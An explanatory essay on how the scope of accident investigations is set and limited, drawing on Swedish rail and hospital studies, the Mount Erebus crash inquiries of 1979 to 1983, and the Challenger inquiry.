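# How political and commercial interests limit what safety investigations examine

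## How the scope of an investigation is decided

A safety investigation examines why an accident happened in order to prevent another, not to assign legal blame. Many countries have permanent bodies that investigate air, rail and sea accidents. Hospitals, nuclear plants and AI companies also investigate their own failures or let outsiders do so. The scope of an investigation is the events, dates, organisations and questions it covers. The people who set the scope, or who can influence those who do, may have a lot to lose, such as a manufacturer's orders or a ministry's reputation.

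Suppose an airliner runs off the end of a wet runway after the pilot touches down too far along it. A warning light that should have alerted the crew was small and low on the panel, where the manufacturer had put it. The regulator had approved the panel without testing it on pilots because the legislature had cut its budget, leaving it with too few engineers for such tests. Each of these facts helps explain why the aircraft left the runway. An investigator who stops at the pilot will recommend more training. One who goes on to the panel will recommend a redesign at the manufacturer's expense, and one who reaches the budget will come into conflict with the legislature. Someone has to decide where the investigation should stop, because that can't be determined from the wreckage alone.

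### Four kinds of investigation

A serious accident often leads to more than one investigation, and these differ in their purpose, in who appoints the investigators and in what the investigators can force people to hand over.

| Kind | Purpose | Who appoints | Usual powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | To find out why the accident happened and prevent another | A permanent board assigns its own staff | Legal access to the site, records and witnesses; can recommend changes but not order them |
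| Public inquiry | To establish in public what happened and who was responsible | A government or legislature, case by case | Can often compel documents and testimony |
| Internal review | Whatever the management asks for | The management of the organisation concerned | Access to its own staff and records, none over outsiders |
| Lawsuit | To decide who is liable and for how much | A claimant starts it and a court presides | Court orders for evidence; ends if the two sides settle |

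A court deciding whether an airline owes money to a passenger's family will examine the regulator's staffing only if one side raises it. An internal review has the quickest access to people and records, but managers commission it, receive it and decide who else may read it. Ministers may write the instructions for a public inquiry into matters that include their own decisions. An independent board has, at least in principle, the most freedom to choose which causes to investigate. It is a permanent body separate from the regulator, the ministry and the industry it examines. But those who receive its safety recommendations are usually free to refuse them.

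### Before the evidence comes in

Limits can begin with the decision about whether to investigate and who does it. *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations* (Cedergren, 2013) describes the European Union's rules for railways, which require every member state to have a permanent and independent board. Once the board hears of an accident, it decides whether to open an investigation. Cedergren interviewed 14 people in the Swedish railway sector, from the investigation board, the safety regulator, the company that runs the tracks and several train operators. One said that investigators need experience of the industry to understand what happened, but that it is hard to have that experience and also be independent of the industry. Another warned that people who come from an operator bring its way of thinking with them and may fail to be critical.

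The investigators then receive or draft their terms of reference, the written instructions that set the investigation's scope and powers. If the instructions for the runway accident cover only the flight, they exclude the approval of the panel ten years earlier, and investigators who leave it out are doing their job. Where no law requires a company to submit to an outside investigation, the company can negotiate the terms with the investigators, as the AI developer OpenAI did in 2026.

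Scope also depends on access to records and people. A body that cannot issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony, has to ask for files and may not know which ones to ask for. Even boards with strong powers rely on the companies they examine, because few others know the equipment as well. Some boards admit a manufacturer or an airline as a party, a participant that supplies facts and expertise. This is useful, but it means that a company helps establish the facts by which others will judge it.

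### Stop rules

At some point the investigators stop asking what caused a cause. That point is the stop rule, whether or not anyone has stated it. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that identifying the causes of an accident after the fact depends on a pragmatic rule of this kind. Every answer to a "why" allows another "why", as Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, observe, and they list the three conditions under which, according to Rasmussen, the search typically ends:

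1. Information is missing, so that the investigators can follow the causal path no further.
2. They reach a familiar, abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation.
3. They reach a cause for which a cure is available.

In the runway case, an investigation may stop for lack of information if the regulator has thrown away its file on the panel. It may also stop at the late touchdown, because an investigator who has seen ten of them may feel no need to look for what caused the eleventh. Or it may stop because the manufacturer already sells a brighter light as a remedy. None of this requires bad faith, but an organisation with a stake in the outcome can help to create these conditions, for instance by losing records or by offering a cheap remedy before anyone has asked about an expensive one.

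The guidance that investigators follow partly determines what counts as a reasonable explanation. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared the accident models in eight investigation manuals (their assumptions about how accidents happen), the kinds of factor the manuals cover, and the activities that make up an investigation. All eight manuals used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several lines of cause and effect join and lead to the accident. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers concluded that investigators find the kinds of cause their model leads them to look for, and that these causes typically become the specific problems that are then fixed.

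The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers studied manuals, not finished investigations, and all eight manuals used the same type of model, so the comparison could not show that investigators with a different model find different causes. For new technology, the right model may also not exist yet. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008), published by the Swedish radiation safety authority (Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten), puts the usual lag of investigation methods behind social and technical change at 20 years or more.

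The same three researchers also interviewed 22 investigators in Sweden about how they worked, mostly in 2007: six in health care, four in road safety, and three each in rail, shipping, nuclear power and the national work environment authority. *Olycksutredning och sedan* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012), a Swedish report on the wider project, drew on those interviews and three more from air traffic control. The investigators described a broad approach but applied it more narrowly. Many analyses stopped at "preventable causes", the point where a practical remedy was already in sight, which is Rasmussen's condition of the available cure. The choice of remedy depended only partly on which causes mattered most, and also on how easily the investigator could come up with a concrete proposal.

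Lundberg and colleagues describe four main kinds of resistance from the people who receive investigators' proposals: objections to cost, unwillingness to follow rules or laws, demands for better justification, and the view that safety is not so important. They point out that an investigation can begin with a balanced set of factors and end up lopsided if certain kinds of remedy have no chance of acceptance. On the whole, the constraints on investigations were more like the organisational weaknesses behind accidents than like mistakes in reasoning.

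Twenty-two interviews can't show how common these constraints are. Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues studied one of them, staffing, more broadly in *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (2010). They sent questionnaires to investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services, and the 108 in their sample regarded staffing for investigations as rather scarce. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson later ran workshops at a Swedish air traffic service in which incident investigators searched their own practice for "blind spots", meaning organisational factors that get in the way of an investigation.

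Cedergren and Petersen studied 35 reports on railway accidents and incidents that the national boards of three Scandinavian countries issued in 2008 and 2009. They marked every sentence in the analysis that described a cause and sorted these sentences by the level of the cause. Depending on the country, 68 to 78 per cent of the sentences concerned equipment, physical processes or the actions of staff, 19 to 27 per cent concerned the company and its management, and only 3 to 5 per cent concerned regulators, government or the coordination between organisations.

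Some boards were much more thorough than others, with a median of 78 such sentences per report at one board and 6 at another. Yet the proportions were similar, even at the board that used no formal method. This suggests that the manual alone does not decide what investigators find. Cedergren and Petersen point to the investigators' careers. Most had worked in technical or operational jobs, such as driving trains or maintenance, and presumably knew less about how things look to a manager or a regulator. That explanation rests on interviews with two people from each board. Part of the reason may simply be that investigators can see a broken wheel at the scene of an accident but not a gap in a regulation.

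### One death, three investigations

If an investigation's purpose and the way its investigators are appointed determine what they look at, different bodies should find different causes for the same event. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) had a rare chance to check this in *One event, three investigations*. In October 2010, a patient at a Swedish university hospital was recovering from heart-valve surgery with a temporary pacemaker. Because the surgical intensive care unit was running short of beds, the doctors on call moved her for the night to the cardiology intensive care unit, whose staff would care for her while the surgical unit kept medical responsibility. A nurse found her lifeless on a routine check, and about six hours after the move she was dead.

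The hospital, the National Board of Health and Welfare (then the health regulator) and the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority all investigated the case. The Authority, an independent board, had never investigated a medical case before.

| | Hospital | Health regulator | Accident authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The hospital's chief medical officer, through the head of the department where she died | The same chief medical officer, by reporting the death | The authority itself |
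| Question | What happened, why, and how to avoid a repetition | Whether the hospital had met its legal duties | What happened, why, and how to avoid a repetition |
| Team | Five staff, four of them from cardiology | Three officials and a medical adviser | Three members and five specialists |
| Time | 4 months | 24 months | 33 months |
| Report | 14 pages | 18 pages | 81 pages |

The hospital and the accident authority each named four causes, three of which were essentially the same: a poor hand-over between staff, unclear responsibility for patients whom one unit looks after for another, and shortcomings in how staff used the cardiac monitor. The hospital's fourth cause was a shortage of nurses on the night shift, and the accident authority's was staff's difficulty in keeping watch over the patient. The regulator, whose task was to review the hospital's investigation, added none. All the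 causes fell within the hospital and within the six hours between the move and the death.

Several findings pointed to causes beyond the events of that night. The regulator's report described bed shortages as a recurring problem wherever heart surgery takes place, but none of the three bodies asked how the problem had arisen. The hospital found that the ward had too few nurses. This was the normal number, which raised the question of who had set it. The accident authority counted 17 incident reports about cardiac monitoring in the same unit between 2006 and 2012, and it noted that the monitor's instruction manual was 366 pages long. The manufacturer examined its own monitor and found no fault. The investigators did not pursue the matter further, and none of them analysed how the staff interacted with the monitor.

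Wrigstad and colleagues attribute the similarity between the three reports to a shared assumption that an accident is a departure from correct procedure close to the patient in time and place. They also note that a hospital's own report is always a main source for the authorities that investigate after it, and so may influence what those authorities notice, and that Swedish law allows the accident authority to address its recommendations only to regulators. The researchers themselves hold that investigators choose causes rather than discover them, and they assessed the reports using questions from a school of safety research that favours wide explanations. The similarity they found does not depend on that position, but their judgement that wider questions would have taught more does, and a single death is not enough evidence to settle whether that judgement is right.

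### From the draft to the recommendation

Once they have finished their analysis, investigators commonly show a draft report to the organisations it concerns. This catches errors, but it also lets a company with its own engineers and lawyers argue for a milder account. Manufacturers do comment on drafts, as one did after the Turkish Airlines crash at Amsterdam in 2009. Drafts usually stay confidential, so outsiders usually cannot compare them with the final text to see what changed.

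Publication sets another limit. An internal review may never be released, and a report that is released may first be redacted, with material removed, often at the request of the investigated body. Wrigstad and colleagues could compare the three Swedish hospital reports only because anyone could request them.

Recommendations come at the end of an investigation, and a recipient can limit the investigation's effect by declining them. Cedergren examined the Swedish rail regulator's replies to 105 recommendations that the investigation board had issued between 2004 and 2011. The replies came about six months after each report. By then, 13 recommendations had led to completed action, 45 to action under way and 28 to plans. The remaining 19, or 18 per cent, had led to no action. The regulator replied that nine of these were outside the recipient's mandate and that ten were irrelevant or unnecessary,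 for example because the rules already required the measure. Nearly all the replies described the recommendation as "considered", including those that promised no action, so the word alone is weak evidence that a recommendation had any effect.

The scope of an analysis can affect whether its recommendations are accepted, as one refusal shows. Some railway carriages rolled away when their brakes lost air, because staff had left them unsecured. The staff did not know the location well, and the infrastructure company's safety plan gave no information about the slope of the track. The board recommended that the regulator make sure that operators' safety systems check the competence of their staff. The regulator answered that it already did so whenever it certified an operator. Its officials complained to Cedergren that the analysis did not support recommendations like this. The complaint was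 reasonable in this case, because the board had traced the causes only as far as the operator and the infrastructure company and had not shown what the regulator had done wrong.

### Good reasons for a narrow scope

An investigation that followed every cause would never end, and there are few investigators. None of the three Scandinavian boards had more than four dedicated railway investigators, and their staff told Cedergren and Petersen that they sometimes struggled to finish a report within the intended 12 months. Examining a legislature's budget decisions would leave them less time to investigate the next derailment.

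Speed also matters, because the same accident can happen again before the investigators finish. The hospital reached its conclusions in four months, but the accident authority took 33 months. By then, a new inspectorate, created after the patient died, had taken over the supervision of Swedish health care, and the recommendations went to it.

Other reasons concern what investigators may reveal. A nurse or pilot who expects punishment will say as little as possible, so a promise of confidentiality can be the only way to learn what happened. Publishing manufacturers' trade secrets would help competitors without making anyone safer. If a prosecution is pending, publishing statements could prejudice the trial, and the prosecutor may hold evidence the safety investigators want.

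Each of these reasons justifies some limits and not others, so it helps to check whether the stated reason covers what is missing. Protecting witnesses is a reason to leave out a name or a transcript, but not a company's maintenance budget. Trade secrecy can justify redacting a design drawing, but it does not explain why the investigators themselves never saw it. A pending trial justifies delay only until the trial ends.

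### What an omission can show

Investigators list what they examined but seldom the questions they did not ask, so an omission usually becomes visible only if someone examines the case again. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group blamed the accident mainly on operators who had broken the rules, with certain features of the reactor making their errors worse. In 1992 the same group revised its account, giving far more weight to the reactor's physical characteristics and the design of its control rods. Someone who read only the 1986 report could not have known how much it left out. Such reviews are rare and do not happen at random, because it takes a persistent critic, a court case or another accident to prompt one. Well-known omissions are therefore a poor guide to how often investigators leave out something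 important.

An omission does not prove that anyone applied pressure. The Scandinavian rail boards were independent, and Cedergren and Petersen attribute the emphasis in the boards' reports to training and experience, not interference. Even so, regulators and government accounted for 5 per cent or less of the causes. An ordinary investigation can therefore be expected to produce a report that does not mention the regulator, so the omission alone is weak evidence of pressure. Better evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a letter, a refused request for records, a passage in the draft that is missing from the final version, or testimony from someone who was there.

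Political and commercial interests can influence an investigation without leaving evidence such as a letter or a changed draft. The Swedish investigators whom Lundberg and colleagues interviewed adapted their proposals to what the recipients would accept. When investigators leave out a proposal because they expect the recipient to refuse it on grounds of cost, the recipient's interests have shaped the result.

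Four questions help to distinguish these possibilities in a given case: who set the scope, what the investigators left out, what reason, if any, was given for the omission, and what evidence shows that it mattered.

In the Swedish hospital case, the head of the department where the patient died commissioned the first investigation, the law set the regulator's question, and the accident authority set its own. None of the three investigations examined why there was a bed shortage or how staff and the monitor worked together. Wrigstad and colleagues report no reason given by any of the bodies for these omissions, and no sign of pressure. The 17 incident reports are some evidence that the omissions mattered. But Wrigstad and colleagues analysed the three investigation reports and did not reinvestigate the death, so it remains unknown whether a wider investigation would have found a cause that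 these three missed.

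## The Mount Erebus crash and the state-owned airline, 1979 to 1983

In November 1979 an Air New Zealand airliner on a sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing everyone aboard. Two official investigations followed. The chief accident inspector named a decision by the captain as the probable cause. A judge with a much wider mandate cleared the crew and blamed the state-owned airline. Both men had the same flight recordings and photographs, which makes it easier to see what the wider mandate added. But the judge also accused the airline's executives of lying to him, and the courts ruled that he had gone too far.

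### The flight

Air New Zealand had flown sightseers to Antarctica since 1977. Flight 901, a DC-10, left Auckland on the morning of 28 November 1979 with 237 passengers and 20 crew. It was due to fly to McMurdo Sound, an inlet about 40 miles wide and still frozen at that time of year, show the passengers the research stations at its southern end, and return to Christchurch. Mount Erebus, a volcano 12,450 feet high, stands on Ross Island, on the eastern side of the sound. None of the pilots had any Antarctic experience, according to the Office of Air Accidents Investigation's *Aircraft Accident Report No. 79-139* (1980).

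The DC-10 could steer itself along a series of waypoints, whose coordinates the crew typed in from a printed flight plan. For 14 months the longitude of the McMurdo waypoint in the airline's ground computer had been wrong by more than two degrees. By chance, the wrong figure produced a safe track down the middle of McMurdo Sound, close to the one military aircraft used. Captain Jim Collins and First Officer Greg Cassin saw a printout with this figure at a briefing 19 days before the flight. At about 1.40 on the morning of departure, airline staff replaced it with the intended figure without telling the crew. This moved the waypoint 27 miles east, so the track now led to Mount Erebus.

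Near Ross Island, Collins found a gap in the cloud and descended through it in two wide turns. He then switched the automatic navigation back on and continued down to 1,500 feet. The air below the cloud was clear, and passengers' photographs taken seconds before the crash show shorelines miles away on either side. A snow slope lay straight ahead under unbroken cloud. In these conditions, known as a whiteout, light scatters between snow and cloud until no shadows remain, and rising ground can look flat. A ground warning alarm sounded about six seconds before impact, too late for the crew to climb away. The aircraft hit the slope at about 260 knots, killing all 257 people aboard.

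### Two mandates

Ron Chippindale, the Chief Inspector of Air Accidents, reached Antarctica the next day. He headed a permanent office administered by the Ministry of Transport but declared independent of it by law. The accident regulations gave him his mandate. They also required him to share his suspicions with anyone he thought partly to blame, and to let them answer and call witnesses before he finished.

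In early March 1980 Chippindale sent a draft to four parties: the airline, the Civil Aviation Division (the regulator, which was part of the same ministry) and the estates of the two pilots. On 10 March the Attorney-General announced a public inquiry, which people had been calling for since soon after the crash. All four parties replied in writing but saved their witnesses for the inquiry, so Chippindale completed his report without the testing of evidence that the regulations allowed.

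The inquiry was a royal commission with a single member, Justice Peter Mahon of the High Court. The government gave him ten questions, printed in the New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981). One was whether anyone had contributed to the crash by failing in a duty, "whether or not that person was on board". Others covered the regulator's conduct and the law on accident investigation.

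| | Chippindale, 1980 | Mahon, 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The accident regulations | Ten questions from the government |
| Powers | Investigated the site, the recorders and the airline's procedures; had to let those he blamed reply | Sworn evidence and cross-examination in public; could accept evidence that a court would refuse |
| Evidence | Wreckage, recordings, photographs, simulator tests, questions to earlier crews, inquiries in the United States and Britain | 52 witnesses over 75 days, 284 exhibits, three weeks of interviews abroad, a visit to the crash site |
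| Main cause | The captain's decision to continue at low level while the crew was unsure of its position | The airline's change of coordinates without telling the crew |
| The crew | Mainly responsible | Not at fault |
| The airline | Errors in its briefing and checks, which did not form part of the probable cause | Responsible, because of poor organisation |

### Where each man stopped

Chippindale did examine the airline and the regulator as well as the crew. His draft listed six possible faults by Collins, one by Cassin, six by the regulator and four by the airline. He divided one of the airline's faults into ten omissions or mistakes in the briefing. His final report noted that three maps at the briefing showed a track well to the west of Erebus, although the airline had not meant them for navigation. It also noted that the airline had asked the regulator on 24 October 1979 to confirm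 that captains no longer needed a supervised flight to Antarctica first, and the regulator agreed the same day.

Chippindale included none of this in his statement of probable cause, which began with "the decision of the captain to continue the flight at low level". NZHistory's *Erebus disaster*, an account by New Zealand's culture ministry, says he explained to reporters that he meant the last thing that had made the accident inevitable, and that other factors had led up to it. He was openly applying a stop rule. Mahon thought this rule followed from the international format for accident reports, but he described that format as providing for a "statement of cause or causes", so custom seems to have mattered more than any requirement to choose one cause.

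The New Zealand Royal Commission also provides a rare record of a change between draft and final text. In March, Chippindale had alleged that Collins failed to climb when he found the high ground ahead obscured. By the end of May, after the replies, the probable cause no longer included any suggestion that Collins knew of high ground ahead. Mahon considered the change significant because a captain who believes he is over flat ice has made a different mistake from one who flies towards a mountain he knows is there.

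Mahon then asked why Collins had trusted the track. He reasoned that no captain would switch the automatic navigation back on at low level unless he was sure where it would take him. Collins's widow had seen her husband working on a map and an atlas with plotting instruments the evening before. Mahon concluded that Collins had plotted the coordinates from the briefing and expected flat ice for miles on every side. Nobody had told Collins of the change, which Mahon attributed to the "unco-ordination and inefficiency" of the airline's Flight Operations Division.

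Mahon also took a different view of the low altitude. The approved minimum was 16,000 feet, or 6,000 feet in a limited area south of Ross Island in good visibility. He found that the airline's captains had not kept to these limits since the first two flights in February 1977, and that briefing officers had told captains they could descend to any level the American controllers approved. By his account, Collins was doing what his employer allowed. Six days before the crash, the regulator passed on to the airline American reports of civil aircraft flying only 1,000 feet above the ground, according to the Office of Air Accidents Investigation. The Office's entry does not name the airline involved, and Qantas also flew to the area.

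Mahon, too, named a single cause, the change of coordinates and the failure to tell the crew, although he listed ten factors and held that the accident would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. If all ten were necessary, choosing one has to rest on a judgement about who should have prevented the accident.

### The airline's documents

On the night of the crash, staff in the airline's Flight Operations section compared the flight plan from the briefing with the one the crew had carried and saw that the coordinates differed. By 30 November the chief executive, Morrison Davis, also knew. He ordered staff to collect all documents about the Antarctic flights in one file and to shred those that were not directly relevant.

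Davis testified that his orders covered only surplus copies, which he did not want employees to leak to the press. Lawyers for the pilots' association and others suggested that he had wanted to conceal the change permanently. The New Zealand Royal Commission could not check the orders because Davis and his staff had given them orally. Mahon noted that the officials who selected the documents seemed to be the people who might have been to blame.

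The loss of co-pilot Cassin's briefing papers is well established. He had left them at home, and an airline employee collected them the day after the crash. Nobody has seen them since. They might have shown which coordinates he had noted down, so it is hard to see how anyone could have thought them irrelevant.

On 1 January 1980 the *Auckland Star* reported that the coordinates had changed without the crew's knowledge. Davis denied this, saying the aircraft had left Auckland with the correct coordinates in its computer. This was true, but he didn't mention that the crew had seen different coordinates at their briefing.

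All this affected Chippindale's report less than it might seem. He learned of the flight path change around 11 December, about two weeks after the crash, and included it. Mahon complained that Chippindale had not made it clear that the path had changed without the crew's knowledge. The complaint is only partly fair, because the facts are in the report. But Chippindale called the old figure the "error" and the new one correct, so a reader could easily take the change for an improvement and miss that it had put the aircraft on a course its crew did not expect.

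The airline's silence may have mattered more on another point. Chippindale wrote that he had found no evidence that the old coordinates had misled the crew. But Collins's widow had told airline staff about the map and the atlas when they visited her soon after the crash, and the airline had held Cassin's papers. Either her account or the papers could have given Chippindale a reason to reconsider. He still kept to his conclusion after the public hearings, by which time he knew of the widow's evidence, so missing information can't explain the whole difference between the two reports.

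### The government's position

The government owned the airline, and its Ministry of Transport contained the regulator and administered the inspector's office. A finding against the airline or the regulator was therefore also a finding against part of the state, which gave ministers a reason to prefer pilot error. There is little evidence that they acted on it during Chippindale's investigation. Chippindale criticised the ministry's regulator. Mahon praised his "total dedication", stressed that the law left him free to criticise anyone, and did not suggest in the chapter on Chippindale's report that anyone had interfered.

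The government's decision to publish Chippindale's report is more open to question. The minister released it on 19 June 1980, less than three weeks before the public hearings began. According to NZHistory, Mahon, the pilots' association, the group representing the dead passengers' estates and Air New Zealand itself had all objected, wanting the hearings to test the report's findings first. Newspapers focused on pilot error, and many people came to believe that the aircraft had been flying in cloud, which Chippindale had never claimed.

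The airline objected to the release of the first report, which makes it harder to see the release as a favour to the airline. Mahon later defended the minister's decision to release it, because relatives had waited nearly seven months for an official account. The same government gave Mahon questions broad enough to cover the airline's management and the regulator. So the first report's narrow scope seems due more to the customary form of such reports, and to Chippindale's view of a captain's duties, than to the state's ownership of the airline.

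### The case for Chippindale's view

In May 1981 Chippindale prepared a commentary listing 66 points of disagreement with Mahon. The Cabinet released it in February 1982, and *The Press* summarised it on 4 February in *Judge tried to clear pilots*. Chippindale conceded that the errors in the briefing were serious and that the airline should have told the crew of the change. He argued mainly that even a reasonable belief about his position does not entitle a captain to descend without checking it.

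The crew could have checked their position. A display showed the aircraft's latitude and longitude throughout, and experts from the manufacturer thought that the weather radar would have shown the high ground clearly if either pilot had studied it. There were other warnings. The audio-visual briefing had placed McMurdo Station 20 miles beyond Erebus, which meant that the route passed over the mountain. Because the mountain stood between the aircraft and the transmitters, the crew also had trouble making contact on short-range radio, and the equipment that measured the distance to McMurdo did not hold a signal. In the cockpit wreckage, investigators found a copy of the instruction that forbade descent below 6,000 feet.

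Chippindale also disputed the evidence about the map. He said that Collins's widow had not mentioned it when he visited her before the hearings. He could not find out where Collins might have obtained a suitable map, and he doubted that anyone would draw a line across a page of a collector's atlas worth $250. He thought that Mahon had presented assumptions as facts, and had relied on statements by interested parties and on information he had gathered in private, which nobody had tested by cross-examination. Chippindale argued that Mahon, in clearing the crew, had treated airline captains as "unthinking automatons".

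The two men also disagreed about what people had said on the flight deck. Chippindale's transcript included remarks that seemed to describe bad visibility, among them "bit thick here eh Bert?" Mahon pointed out that nobody there was called Bert and concluded that no one had spoken those words. Chippindale stood by his version. He had worked with sound laboratories in the United States and Britain and had spent many hours on the tape himself.

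His argument about the instruments is the strongest of these, because it holds even if Collins did plot the old track. *Chippindale Report*, a page on the pilots' association website erebus.co.nz, replies that he did not understand what a whiteout does to a crew that is already sure of its position. Such a crew sees what it expects to see and has no obvious reason to check. Both points can be true, since the crew could have discovered the error even though the airline had given it every reason to think there was none. How much weight each deserves depends partly on whether the purpose is to judge the captain or to prevent another crash. For prevention, the airline's part seems more useful to know, because the next crew could have received the same faulty briefing.

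### What the courts rejected

Mahon went beyond the cause of the crash and accused the airline's executives and management pilots of conspiring to mislead the inquiry. He called their evidence "an orchestrated litany of lies" and ordered the airline to pay $150,000 towards the government's costs. His report had gone to the police before it appeared because of possible criminal charges, according to *Airline executives blamed for DC10 disaster* (*The Press*, 28 April 1981).

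Air New Zealand, Davis and Ian Gemmell went to the Court of Appeal. It ruled that Mahon had breached natural justice, the legal duty to be fair, because he had not given the people he accused a chance to answer the allegation. It also found that he had acted outside his jurisdiction, and it cancelled the costs order against the airline. Mahon resigned from the High Court and appealed to the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court. The government paid his costs. In 1983 the Privy Council "very reluctantly" agreed with the Court of Appeal and dismissed his appeal, but praised his "brilliant and painstaking investigative work", according to NZHistory.

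In these rulings, the courts rejected the way Mahon had reached and published his finding of organised deception, but they did not overturn his explanation of the crash. Cooke, Richardson and colleagues, in *Judgments of the Court of Appeal of New Zealand*, reviewed "aspects" of his report, and neither court proposed another cause. A ruling that people had no chance to answer an accusation also does not establish that they told the truth.

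The scope of the inquiry was part of the problem. *Peter Mahon*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, summarises the Court of Appeal's decision as a finding that Mahon had exceeded his terms of reference. The ten questions in those terms covered the flight, the people with duties towards it, the regulator and the accident law. None was directly about whether the airline's managers had conspired after the crash. The last question, on other facts that aviation authorities should know for public safety, came closest, but it is a weak basis for an accusation of conspiracy.

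Chippindale's procedure was more limited than Mahon's, but the regulations required him to put each suspected fault to the party concerned before he published. Mahon needed the same safeguard. He had sworn testimony and 75 days of hearings, but he did not put the gravest allegation in his report to those it accused.

Mahon could have explained the crash without that allegation. His evidence for the explanation was the change of coordinates, the recordings, the briefing and the widow's account. The destroyed documents were worth reporting whatever Davis had intended. By adding a finding that did not survive in court, Mahon gave critics a reason to distrust the rest of his report.

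### The official record since then

For years the state had two conflicting accounts of the crash and did not choose between them. In 1986 Chippindale complained to a broadcasting complaints body that he and his office had been treated unfairly. *Broadcasting Complaint Analysis* (NZ Gazette, 1988) reports that the body agreed with him that the royal commission's report had not changed his own report. The body also said that the public might be left with two conflicting reports and would have to draw its own conclusions.

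The Minister of Transport, Maurice Williamson, finally tabled Mahon's report in Parliament in 1999. He had been a corporate planner at Air New Zealand at the time of the crash. In a statement carried by the news site Scoop, he said Chippindale's report had until then been the only official account, because nobody had tabled Mahon's. Some people who had taken part in the two investigations replied that he should also table the court judgments.

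In October 2009 the airline's chief executive, Rob Fyfe, apologised for its failures and for its treatment of the victims' families. Maria Collins, the captain's widow, said she still hoped to clear her husband's name. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern apologised on behalf of the government on 28 November 2019, the fortieth anniversary of the crash. LawLink (2020) described hers as a full apology.

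## Challenger and Columbia, two inquiries into NASA

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. A presidential commission investigated the Challenger accident and chose not to review budgets. NASA appointed the board that investigated the Columbia accident, under rules that seemed to give the agency a say in the work. Yet the board traced the causes further than the commission had, as far as Congress and the White House.

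### The two accidents

A shuttle had a winged orbiter for the crew, a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol made the booster motors in segments at its Utah plant, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments. At ignition, the pressure inside bulged the steel casing and opened each joint slightly, so the rings had to spring back into shape to close the gap. Cold rubber does this slowly, and on the morning of 28 January 1986 the joints were at about 29°F. Hot gas escaped through the lowest joint of the right-hand booster, the flame reached the external tank, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

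Lockheed Martin built Columbia's external tank, and Rockwell built the orbiter. About 82 seconds after the launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of the tank's foam insulation broke off and hit the front edge of the orbiter's left wing. Engineers who had seen the strike on film asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the orbiter broke up over Texas.

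### Reagan's commission

NASA itself reviewed the 1967 fire that killed three Apollo astronauts, according to Physics Today's *Challenger calamity* (August 1986). The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe* reported that President Reagan feared the public would see another internal review as a whitewash. Within a week of the Challenger accident, he appointed a panel under William Rogers, a former Attorney General and Secretary of State, and gave it 120 days. Most people call the panel the Rogers Commission, but its formal name was the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

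The commission eventually had 13 members. Neil Armstrong, the first man on the Moon, was vice-chairman. The others included the physicist Richard Feynman, an Air Force general, an executive of Hughes Aircraft and the astronaut Sally Ride, who still worked for NASA. The commission had 43 full-time staff and about 140 part-time specialists, and it interviewed more than 160 people. NASA's own panels still supplied much of the technical analysis.

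At first the commission was only supposed to oversee NASA's inquiry. A former staff member's memoir on the website The Days Forward describes how that changed. During a visit outside Washington, Rogers asked for a telephone and spoke to the President. Alton Keel, the staff member's boss, then told him that the commission would conduct the investigation itself. Rogers also asked NASA to keep anyone who had taken part in the launch decision off its investigating teams.

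Writers on Challenger often repeat that Reagan told Rogers, "Whatever you do, don't embarrass NASA." The quotation is poorly sourced. It appears in an extract from a later popular history on the website Bunk, which doesn't say who heard the remark, so it is hearsay. *Why Challenger Was Doomed* (Trento and Trento, 1987), an early account of politics at NASA, does not contain it, although this means little because the book's story ends soon after the explosion.

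In public, however, Reagan said he expected the commission to find out "whether anyone knowingly just gambled and took a chance", as the Los Angeles Times' *Probe to Find Out if NASA ‘Gambled,’ President Says* reported. He could have told Rogers, the commission's chairman, something different in private. But the commission's report embarrassed NASA badly, so if Reagan gave the instruction, Rogers did not follow it very far. The arguments over the wording of the report are better evidence of a wish to protect the agency.

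### Thiokol's objection

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers held a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. They advised against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature of an earlier launch after which they had found severe erosion of the seals. Thiokol's executives at first agreed, and the company officially recommended against launching, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*. Marshall's managers challenged the reasoning. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

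The senior managers in charge of the launch did not hear about this, and it seems the head of the agency did not either. William Graham, then acting administrator, told Trento and Trento that he first learned of the O-ring problem about ten days after the accident, when a colleague, Phil Culbertson, warned him of an article due in the *New York Times*. Culbertson said he had told Graham within hours of the accident that a booster might be to blame. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because Graham could have heard that a booster was suspected without learning of the known fault in its seals.

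The commission learned of the conference from Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site. At a closed session in February, he heard a NASA manager give what he thought was an incomplete account, and he spoke up from the audience. At the public hearings that followed, Thiokol's engineers testified that they had discussed the joints for years. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers at both Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known about the danger in the joints.

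The commission found that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds "in order to accommodate a major customer". NASA was considering a second supplier for the boosters at the time, so Thiokol could have lost business. The company's contract also gave it little reason to hold out, because NASA's incentives rewarded controlling costs and meeting schedules far more than safety, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). But an explosion would cost Thiokol much more than a delay, so a manager who really expected an explosion would have had a strong commercial reason to refuse.

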